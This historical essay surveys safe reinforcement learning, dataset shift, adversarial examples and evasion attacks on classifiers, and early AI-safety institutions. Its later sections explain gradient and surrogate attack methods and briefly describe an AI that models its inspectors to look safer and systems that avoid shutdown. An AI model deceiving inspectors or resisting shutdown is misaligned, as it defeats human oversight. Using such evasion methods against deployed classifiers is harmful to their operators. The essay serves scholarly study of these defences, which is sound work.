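The answer is q = ½. The robot tosses a coin before each trip and earns 8.9 on average. This is a very small constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual setting of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The constrained kind adds a cost C, such as 1 for each fall, and asks for the policy that solves

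max over π of E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference on maximizing reward over a sequence of decisions while satisfying constraints. If there are finitely many states and the designer knows the probabilities of moving between them, linear programming can find the best policy that meets the constraints. New York State's tax department used a form of constrained reinforcement learning to decide how to pursue debts, with legal and staffing limits as the constraints.

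The penalty and the limit are closely related, since a penalty of 90 gives the two routes equal expected value. To find that penalty, the designer has to know both the payoffs and the chance of a fall, but the designer can set a limit without knowing either. Under the limit, however, a coin flip picks the route, and half of the trips still carry a 2% risk. Randomizing doesn't make that risk acceptable to someone who thinks 2% is too much for one irreplaceable robot. García and Fernández add that the right threshold is hard to choose, and that constraints of this type do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

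### Guarantees that hold during learning

Many of these methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training, which doesn't help if the robot is damaged during training. Sascha Engelbrecht, a postdoctoral researcher associated with Andrew Barto's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, began a line of work that applied Lyapunov functions to this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) set out how to combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning, and *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) developed the approach. The agent can take only actions that reduce a Lyapunov function, so it reaches its target even if it chooses among them at random. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

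Perkins and Barto's main test was a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing upright from hanging. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The Lyapunov function was the energy the pendulum still needed to reach upright. In one version of the experiment, every available action added energy. In another, the agent had those actions and some ordinary ones. In the version with the least built-in knowledge, it had none of the energy-adding actions. They trained the agent 25 times in each version.

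| Result in test trials | Only energy-adding actions | Both kinds | No energy-adding actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten trials that reached the goal | 100% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| Average time, last 1,000 trials | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Longest trial | 35.2 s | over 900 s | over 900 s |

The agent in the middle column always had safe actions available, but it sometimes learned not to use them and never reached the goal. Restricting an agent to safe actions also ruled out the fastest way up, which includes pushing against the pendulum's swing to turn it round sooner. Results for a simulated robot arm with three joints were similar. The constrained agent's worst test trial had a cost of 2,412, against 244,510 for the unconstrained agent, but after long training its average cost was higher, at 320 against 284.

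Perkins and Barto needed the equations of motion to find a Lyapunov function. They acknowledged that anyone with these equations can let the agent learn in simulation, where crashes do no damage. They hoped to use robust control to extend the method to machines whose equations are only partly known.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, started from a mistaken assumption in the theory of exploration. Most exploration algorithms came with proofs of efficiency, but the proofs assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is forgivable. A crashed helicopter cannot fly home. They therefore called a policy safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, another policy can bring it back to its starting state s₀:

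P(the agent returns to s₀ after recall) ≥ δ

The agent must know which return policy to use. Suppose a room has two doors, and the agent knows that one leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. Entering the room is unsafe, even though a way back certainly exists.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel calculated a lower bound on the chance of return by subtracting a correction wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They first found the best policy for returning, and then the most informative exploration that kept the bound above δ. The second step is a constrained Markov decision process, for which they cite Altman. The best policies usually involved random choices, as with the two routes, and sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel removed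 the randomness by always taking the safest of the actions that the policy might choose, which would make our robot take the long route every time.

They tested the method on a map of a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one, with a simulated rover that could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. Such a rover can easily enter a crater and never leave. The score was how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. Their method scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70, but at 1.0 the rover could not explore at all. Some safety therefore improved exploration here, but stricter safety reduced the gain. The result comes from one stretch of terrain, and the ordinary explorer would presumably have done better in a landscape without craters. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov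 Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation, for a rover that starts in an area it knows to be safe and cautiously expands it.

This demand for reversibility resembles a rule in Weld and Etzioni's planner, which would not delete files that it could not restore. Moldovan and Abbeel do not cite that planner, but they do cite work by Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin, a control engineer at Berkeley, who had used reachability analysis to define safe regions. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that safety can't always be a property of states, since a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state.

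Tomlin's group combined its safe regions with learning in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017). The method computes a safe set from an approximate model and lets any learning algorithm control the machine within that set. A safety controller overrides the algorithm when this is needed to maintain the computed guarantee, or when new measurements cast doubt on the model behind the guarantee. The researchers tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which learned to control itself by trial and error without crashing and retreated safely when they subjected it to a strong disturbance in flight. Their model treated the craft as a single point with mass, so the guarantee did not need a very detailed description of the machine.

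NASA's F-15 had a similar arrangement, since its monitors could also take control away from the learning network.

### Constrained policy optimisation

By 2017 researchers wanted to train policies that were neural networks with thousands of parameters, too many for linear programming. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm for training such networks under constraints. CPO collects experience with the current policy and uses it to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. If an error takes the policy over the limit and no permitted change would bring it back, CPO uses the next update only to reduce cost.

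They proved that the expected cost after each ideal update is at most

d + √(2η) γε/(1 − γ)²

where η is the permitted step size and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any one state, from switching to the new policy's actions. This is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is empty once ε passes about 0.07. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations that the theorem does not cover.

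The experiments are better evidence that CPO works. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they gathered apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept violations near the allowed limit during training, while an established method that adjusts a penalty as it learns often overshot or undershot the limit. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on a four-legged robot in the circle task. With a penalty of 1, the robot ignored the boundary, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. This is the same problem as in the two-route example, except that nobody could calculate the critical penalty in advance.

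CPO limits the average cost, so an agent may still enter forbidden states while it trains, which is acceptable in a simulator. For a quadrotor near people, the approach of Fisac and colleagues gives much more protection. However, it needs a model of the machine and a computation that would be infeasible for a humanoid robot like the one Achiam and colleagues trained, whose state has 102 dimensions.

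### Motives and citations

These researchers gave practical reasons for their work. Moldovan and Abbeel wrote about model helicopters and Mars rovers, García and Fernández about expensive robots, and Achiam and colleagues about a factory arm that might injure people working nearby. The US National Science Foundation supported Perkins and Barto, and both it and the US Army supported Moldovan and Abbeel. A Spanish ministry helped fund García and Fernández's 2015 survey.

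None of those three works cites anyone from the futurist stream. Perkins and Barto cite Weld and Etzioni, but only as an example of growing interest in safety. They discuss more closely Diana Gordon's "Asimovian adaptive agents" (2000), in which a verification program checks each change that an agent's learning component proposes and allows only the safe ones. They contrast these repeated checks with their own method, which restricts the agent to safe actions from the start. The closest García and Fernández come to the futurist stream is citing Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised general intelligence, on environments where every state remains reachable.

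However, missing citations are weaker evidence of a lack of influence than they look. The 2015 survey defines safe reinforcement learning in terms of problems where it is "important to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". Perkins and Barto had used exactly these words in 2002, but the survey doesn't cite them. The phrase must have reached the survey by a route its reference list doesn't show, perhaps through another paper. The survey also omits Tomlin's group, which suggests that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers were not always reading each other's work.

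The case for a separate origin therefore rests more on dates and methods. Heger's paper came six years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and the main tools came from control theory and operations research. There is also good evidence that later work in this field drew on earlier work. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the 2012 paper on reversible exploration and the 2017 paper on CPO, and both build on Altman's constrained Markov decision processes. Aviv Tamar, who also co-wrote the CPO paper, had earlier worked on robust Markov decision processes and on limiting variance.

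The CPO paper also connects this research to the AI safety literature. To show that safe exploration matters, Achiam and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel together with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which had made safe exploration one of its five problems. The constrained formulation predated *Concrete Problems*.

### Safe reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

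The separate methods have since largely merged. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) used Lyapunov functions to solve constrained Markov decision processes, and OpenAI's Safety Gym later gave researchers a common set of constrained tasks. But in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged that safe learning algorithms were still at an early stage compared with safe control.

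Recent work often trains a neural network to learn the reachability function V instead of calculating it exactly. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), the agent maximises reward where V is zero or less and tries to recover everywhere else. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that learn from stored data, which avoids dangerous exploration during training. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) addresses exploration in unknown surroundings where actions have random effects. The older risk criteria are also still in use. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives model-free learning algorithms for an exponential criterion of the kind that Mihatsch and Neuneier had found awkward.

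A learned V is only an estimate, so the proof that holds for an exactly calculated V does not apply to it. Researchers now try to recover part of the guarantee statistically, by testing the network on fresh samples and bounding how often it is wrong. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which cites the framework of Fisac and colleagues, aims to provide such a probabilistic guarantee for robots that steer using camera images and a learned model of their surroundings.

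## Dataset shift and adversarial examples, 2000 to 2018

Testing a network on fresh samples bounds its errors only if those samples resemble the inputs it will receive in use. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers studied unintended differences between the two, such as a noisier room or a new group of patients, and called the problem dataset shift, also known as distribution shift. Computer security researchers studied differences that an opponent creates on purpose.

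### Weighting the training data

A speech recogniser might get 2% of recordings wrong when the speaker is in a quiet room and 20% when the room is noisy. If 90% of the developer's test recordings are quiet, the measured error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Customers who make half of their recordings in noisy places will see an error rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. Their rate is higher only because more of their recordings are noisy; the recogniser and its error rate on each kind of recording are the same.

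Let p₀(x) be the probability of an input x in the developer's data and p*(x) its probability in use. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the case in which these differ but the relation between inputs and correct answers y stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

Statisticians call this covariate shift, since "covariate" is their word for an input. The remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's contribution to the loss by

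w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

Inputs that are common in use but rare in the data then count for more. In the speech example, a quiet recording has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a noisy one 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 test recordings, the 900 quiet ones contain 18 errors and the 100 noisy ones contain 20. The weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 110 errors per 1,000, which is the 11% error rate that customers will see. The developer needs customers' recordings to estimate p*(x), but doesn't need transcripts of them. The developer can also use the same weights in training, so that the model fits noisy speech better.

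Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 recordings give an estimate about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones would. If only one recording in 1,000 were noisy, its weight would be 500, and the estimated error rate would be about 1% if the recogniser got that recording right and about 51% if it got it wrong. If none were noisy, no weighting could make up for the missing data. The same is true of Ladkin's software with the hidden maintenance mode.

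The assumption that p(y | x) stays the same is harder to check than the weights. Many people in the southern United States pronounce "pen" like "pin", and a recogniser trained on speakers from elsewhere will write "pin" for that sound. If the developer starts selling it in the South, the new recordings may sound just like the old ones, so all the weights are close to 1 and the estimated error rate hardly changes. But some of the new speakers meant "pen", so p*(y | x) is different, and nobody can detect this without collecting labels, which means finding out what the speakers actually said.

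Other assumptions are easier to test. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but the disease may cause the same symptoms as before. The distribution of diagnoses, p(y), then changes, while the distribution of symptoms for each diagnosis, p(x | y), doesn't. This limits which symptom distributions are possible among new patients, so a hospital can at least detect a mismatch without knowing their diagnoses.

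### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A more modest aim is to recognise when a model is likely to be unreliable. Anomaly detectors estimate p₀(x), the distribution of the training inputs, and raise an alarm when a new input's probability falls below a threshold. Engineers had long done something similar for machines. In 1988 Michèle Basseville surveyed methods for detecting changes in signals and systems in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. Research on dataset shift and control theory overlap here. However, a model can get an unusual input right and a familiar one wrong, as with "pin" and "pen".

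A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. Suppose the speech recogniser assigns 96.2% confidence to every transcription. On the original mix, 96.2% of its transcriptions are correct, so it is calibrated. On the customers' mix, it still assigns 96.2% confidence, but only 89% of its transcriptions are correct.

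In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed 10,000 images of random noise to a neural network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They could train a network to reject this noise perfectly, but it still failed on noise they had altered slightly to fool it.

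Researchers also tried to estimate a deployed model's error rate without labels. Suppose two recognisers judge whether a recording contains a certain word, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82% of customers' recordings, then a is 0.9, provided they do better than chance. This works even if customers' recordings are nothing like the training data, but it needs independent errors. Models trained on similar data could well make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

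### Spam filters and opponents who adapt

Spammers deliberately break the assumption of covariate shift. If messages full of ordinary words were almost always legitimate in the filter's training data, a spammer has reason to fill advertisements with such words, and the correct answer for the same input then changes. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for data that change over time don't solve this problem, because they don't allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

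"Adversarial Classification" (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to a message carried a penalty, and the spammer looked for the changes with the smallest total penalty that would bring the score below the threshold. In one version, the spammer could only add words, with a penalty of 1 per word and a reward of 20 for each message that got through, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile.

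Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters against a simulated spammer, using a linguistics mailing list's archive of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first, and all 481 once the spammer had added words. They then built a filter that takes an innocent-looking message and works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as this one. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

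These results assume that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game over more rounds, with the spammer adding words to disguise spam, it did not stabilize. Words that helped spam pass the filter in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked what an attacker who didn't know a spam filter's scores could do by sending messages and seeing which ones it blocked. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results, and compare the total to a threshold. The attacker changes a blocked message into an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must affect the verdict, so the attacker adjusts it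 until the message is right at the threshold, and from there measures how much each other feature matters. For features that are simply present or absent, such as words, determining whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. Even without determining this, an attacker can get a message accepted with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek defended working out these attacks on the ground that defenders can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

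In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and possible defences in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* It distinguishes causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a finished classifier. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* concerns causative attacks. The taxonomy also distinguishes attacks on integrity, which let something bad through, from attacks on availability, which make the system useless. For example, a spammer who disguises one message to get it past a filter is making an exploratory attack on integrity. If the spammer instead sends mail full of ordinary words so that the filter, retrained on it, starts to block legitimate messages, that is a causative attack on availability.

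### Following the gradient

Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool, because an attacker could not just look for the largest weights. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and found that, when the classifier was nonlinear, their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli, two security researchers at the University of Cagliari, recall reading this and wondering what would happen if somebody designed the attack for nonlinear classifiers.

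The answer was to use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each feature. In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, whose co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov themselves, presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they posted online in 2017. Let g(x) be the score, with positive values for files that the classifier labels malicious, and let x⁰ be the original file. The attacker solves

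minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, moves back to the boundary if it has gone beyond d_max, and repeats. For PDF files there is a further constraint, since removing content could break the malicious code, so the attacker may only add. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later survey, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and that nonlinear ones were vulnerable too.

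An attacker who can't see the classifier can collect similar data, train a surrogate, and attack that instead. The surrogate's score is unreliable where it has had little training data, so Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that draws the altered file towards known legitimate ones. This makes an anomaly detector a weaker defence, because the altered files look more like familiar inputs. Biggio and Roli describe a later test on a vision system trained to recognise 28 objects for iCub, a humanoid robot. The defence rejected images whose internal representations in the network were far from those of the training data, but it stopped only small alterations. With larger alterations, the network represented an image of laundry detergent almost exactly as it represented a cup, although the picture still looked like detergent.

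### A discovery made while looking for something else

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not trying to evade anything. They wanted to know what neural networks learn, and asked how little one must change an image to change its label. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the permitted range

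Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation method that trades the size of r against the network's loss on the wrong label. They had expected to see visible changes to the object or its background, according to Biggio and Roli. Instead, changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

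Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 digit images in two and trained a network on each half. When they took adversarial examples made for one network and enlarged the changes somewhat, the other network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Because the networks shared no training images, the cause could not be a quirk of one training set. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as every real number has a rational number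 close to it.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, which starts with a linear classifier. Its score for an input x with n features is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most e. The score rises most if the attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by e and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by e. Each change then contributes e|wᵢ|, so the score moves by

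e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = emn

where m is the average absolute weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and e = 0.02, this is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a move from −1 to +1 raises the probability of a class from 27% to 73%, although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range.

This also explains why random noise has so little effect. If the direction of each change were random, most of the contributions would cancel. With all weights equal to 0.01 in size, the typical move would be e × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. The advantage of choosing the directions well grows with the square root of the number of features, and images have many features.

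Neural networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss J as if it were linear near the image and changed every pixel by

e × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. With e = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a visible change that leaves them easy for people to read, a network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

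If the linear explanation is right, different models should make the same mistakes, because they learn similar weights from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for a deep network on two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and a simple linear-type model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a strongly nonlinear model agreed 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. These results support a large role for linearity but leave some shared mistakes unexplained. Later experiments also found changes to inputs that fooled models despite pointing away from the gradient, which a purely linear account would not predict.

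The method was fast enough to make a defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary and adversarial examples, computing new adversarial examples as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left the error rate near 90%. However, the adversarially trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

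### Training against the worst case

A network trained against a one-step attack may still fail against an attack that takes many steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by stating what a robust network should achieve. Let S be the set of changes that the attacker may make, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Training should then solve

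min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker must find the change δ that maximizes the loss, and in the outer part, the defender must find parameters θ that keep this maximum loss small. If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of.

Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient step and returns to the permitted set whenever a step goes outside it. To check whether this missed much worse attacks, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It produced many different altered images, but their losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients would not find anything much worse. A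 rare and far more damaging change could still lie somewhere the method doesn't reach.

| Attack | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has full access to the network | over 89% | 46% |
| Attacker must transfer examples from another model | over 95% | over 64% |

An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range for the digits, and by up to 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Larger networks did better, because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated to stay far enough from every training image. Even so, the photograph classifier misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest attack.

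This min-max objective has the same form as the one in robust control, but Mądry and colleagues trace it to robust optimisation and the statistician Abraham Wald, not to control engineers. The two objectives may be alike because they have a common origin. Biggio and colleagues had already described min-max methods as one of two established approaches to security in machine learning.

### Who was first, and what they were after

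Biggio and Roli complain that many papers on deep learning date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when work by Szegedy and colleagues attracted wide attention. They date it from spam research in 2004 and point to a 2007 workshop, a journal special issue and an annual security workshop that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. In their view, deep learning researchers spent years rediscovering what security researchers already knew. For example, a defence called distillation hid the gradients that attackers follow, but it failed against attacks developed on a surrogate model, a method Biggio and colleagues had used in 2013.

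Biggio and Roli are plainly right that the work on spam came first, though they have an interest in the matter, but this doesn't show that it influenced the work on neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 references, none of them on computer security, and Goodfellow and colleagues cite no computer security work either. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two discoveries as parallel. The work on neural networks therefore probably did not descend from the work on spam, even though both arrived at similar optimisation problems. Independent discovery is easier to believe here than it usually is with a shared method, because everyone who trains a neural network already follows a gradient, and an attacker only has to apply the same technique to the input instead of the weights.

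The different starting points led to different measures of success. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the label, which shows how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test of security, because a real attacker would make any change available to them to get a confident wrong answer. A spammer doesn't care whether a message looks almost the same as before, as long as it still sells the product. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the amount of change allowed, since a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs may lose accuracy faster as the allowed change grows.

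Few of these researchers described their work as safety research. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to reduce the manual work of repairing spam filters, and listed fraud detection and counterterrorism among other uses. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to understand how networks work and make them more accurate. Adversarial training reduced one network's error rate on unaltered images of digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues came closest to describing their work as safety research, since they cited autonomous cars as a reason for it, but they grouped the cars with face recognition and malware detection as "security-critical systems". Researchers later disputed whether imperceptible changes matter for safety.

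This research has some personal connections with earlier work on safety. Dalvi and colleagues worked in the same department at the University of Washington as Weld and Etzioni, who had designed a planner to avoid doing harm. Dalvi and colleagues cite the pair, but for a program that compares prices in online shops, which they give as an example of software that merchants try to defeat.

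## First contacts between engineers and futurists, 2008 to 2015

Oren Etzioni, who had designed the planner with Weld, came back to the subject in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) named him to a panel of 25 researchers to consider the long-term effects of AI, including the possibility of people losing control of it. The association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its terms of reference mention I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The panel included Diana Spears, who had written "Asimovian adaptive agents" as Diana Gordon, but nobody from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's.

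Most of the panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the members doubted both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and that one subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The members still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. They had reviewed work on formal versions of Asimov's laws, a subject on which Spears and Etzioni had both published. So the futurists' warnings helped give the panel a reason to meet, but its technical advice probably came from the members' own field. In undated slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel found them too alarmist.

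### Yampolskiy's new field

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted engineers to take superintelligence seriously. In 2011 he presented a conference paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, in which he opposed letting machines make ethical decisions and called for a science of safety engineering instead. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute, then expanded it into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that a machine much more intelligent than people could get around any rule people impose on it, so it must have goals that favour people from the start. Their "grand challenge" is to develop a safety mechanism that still works after a machine has redesigned itself thousands of times. Ideally, each version would prove that the next one is safe.

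They point out that mathematical logic may rule this out. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves □P → P, where □P means "the system can prove P", then it also proves P. A machine that trusted every proof in its own system would accept □P → P for every statement P, even a false one, and could then prove anything. It therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor will act only on what the same system proves.

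As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox suggest confining the machine so that it can exchange information with the outside world only through authorised channels. People would ask it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist who has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask which to try first. The machine would only choose between two options that a human invented, which leaves very little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would waste three years. Yampolskiy and Fox also propose review boards that could restrict or ban research on general AI.

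Yampolskiy and Fox took the name of safety engineering but hardly any of its methods. The confinement problem comes from computer security, and the review boards are modelled on medical ethics committees and on the biologists who drew up rules for genetic research at Asilomar in 1975. Yampolskiy and Fox don't discuss hazard analysis, fault trees or safety cases. They do cite papers by Spears as earlier work in their field, but they also cite one of those papers among responses to Asimov's laws, an approach they reject.

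### What Yudkowsky's institute took from engineers

By 2014 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its director, Luke Muehlhauser, was interviewing people who worked on safety-critical systems. One was Armando Tacchella, who had developed a way to verify neural networks. He explains in MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014) that the method could also repair a network by retraining it on the counterexamples that verification produced. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), Muehlhauser describes two "cultures" among AI scientists. Those in the first, where he places most machine-learning researchers, build a system that works and try to make it safe near the end. Those in the second believe that strong guarantees usually require designing for safety from the beginning.

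In an August 2014 essay on the groundwork for safe general AI, MIRI (2014) cited a good deal of engineering literature, including Rushby on safety cases, Spears on checking an agent again after it has learned, and American military programmes for more secure software. MIRI distinguished research on verifying that a system meets its requirements from research on what those requirements should be, and focused mainly on the second, partly because fewer people were working on it. It also argued that conventional categories of software failure would miss some hazards. For example, a system that models its inspectors could choose actions that make it look safer than it is, so even a long record of good inspections would be poor evidence of safety. MIRI therefore knew of the engineering work by 2014, but its own mathematics came mostly from elsewhere.

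At a meeting recorded in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, told MIRI that he often discussed its "bad strategy" with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". According to MIRI's notes of another conversation, in January 2014, Steinhardt said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar piece, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited about that framing.

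### The Puerto Rico conference and its research priorities

Meanwhile, Horvitz had persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, lists "loss of control" among the study's topics and suggests that progress in theorem proving and program verification would be relevant to it. Selman thought many AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009, chiefly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Older planning and reasoning methods had relied on being given a description of the world, which machine perception could now supply.

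In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers and futurists together in Puerto Rico. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, and Elon Musk donated ten million dollars for research. The letter referred readers to a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. *Research Priorities* sorts the technical work under four headings and covers each heading twice, once for existing kinds of system and once for machines that might surpass people.

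| Heading | Aim | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system has certain formal properties | Robots in partly unknown surroundings | Systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
| Validity | Ensure that a system that meets its requirements does nothing unwanted | Requirements that leave something out | Machines that must learn human values |
| Security | Prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders | Malware and exploitable bugs | Containing a system that may itself attack |
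| Control | Let people correct a system once it is running | Handing a car back to its driver | Systems that avoid being switched off |

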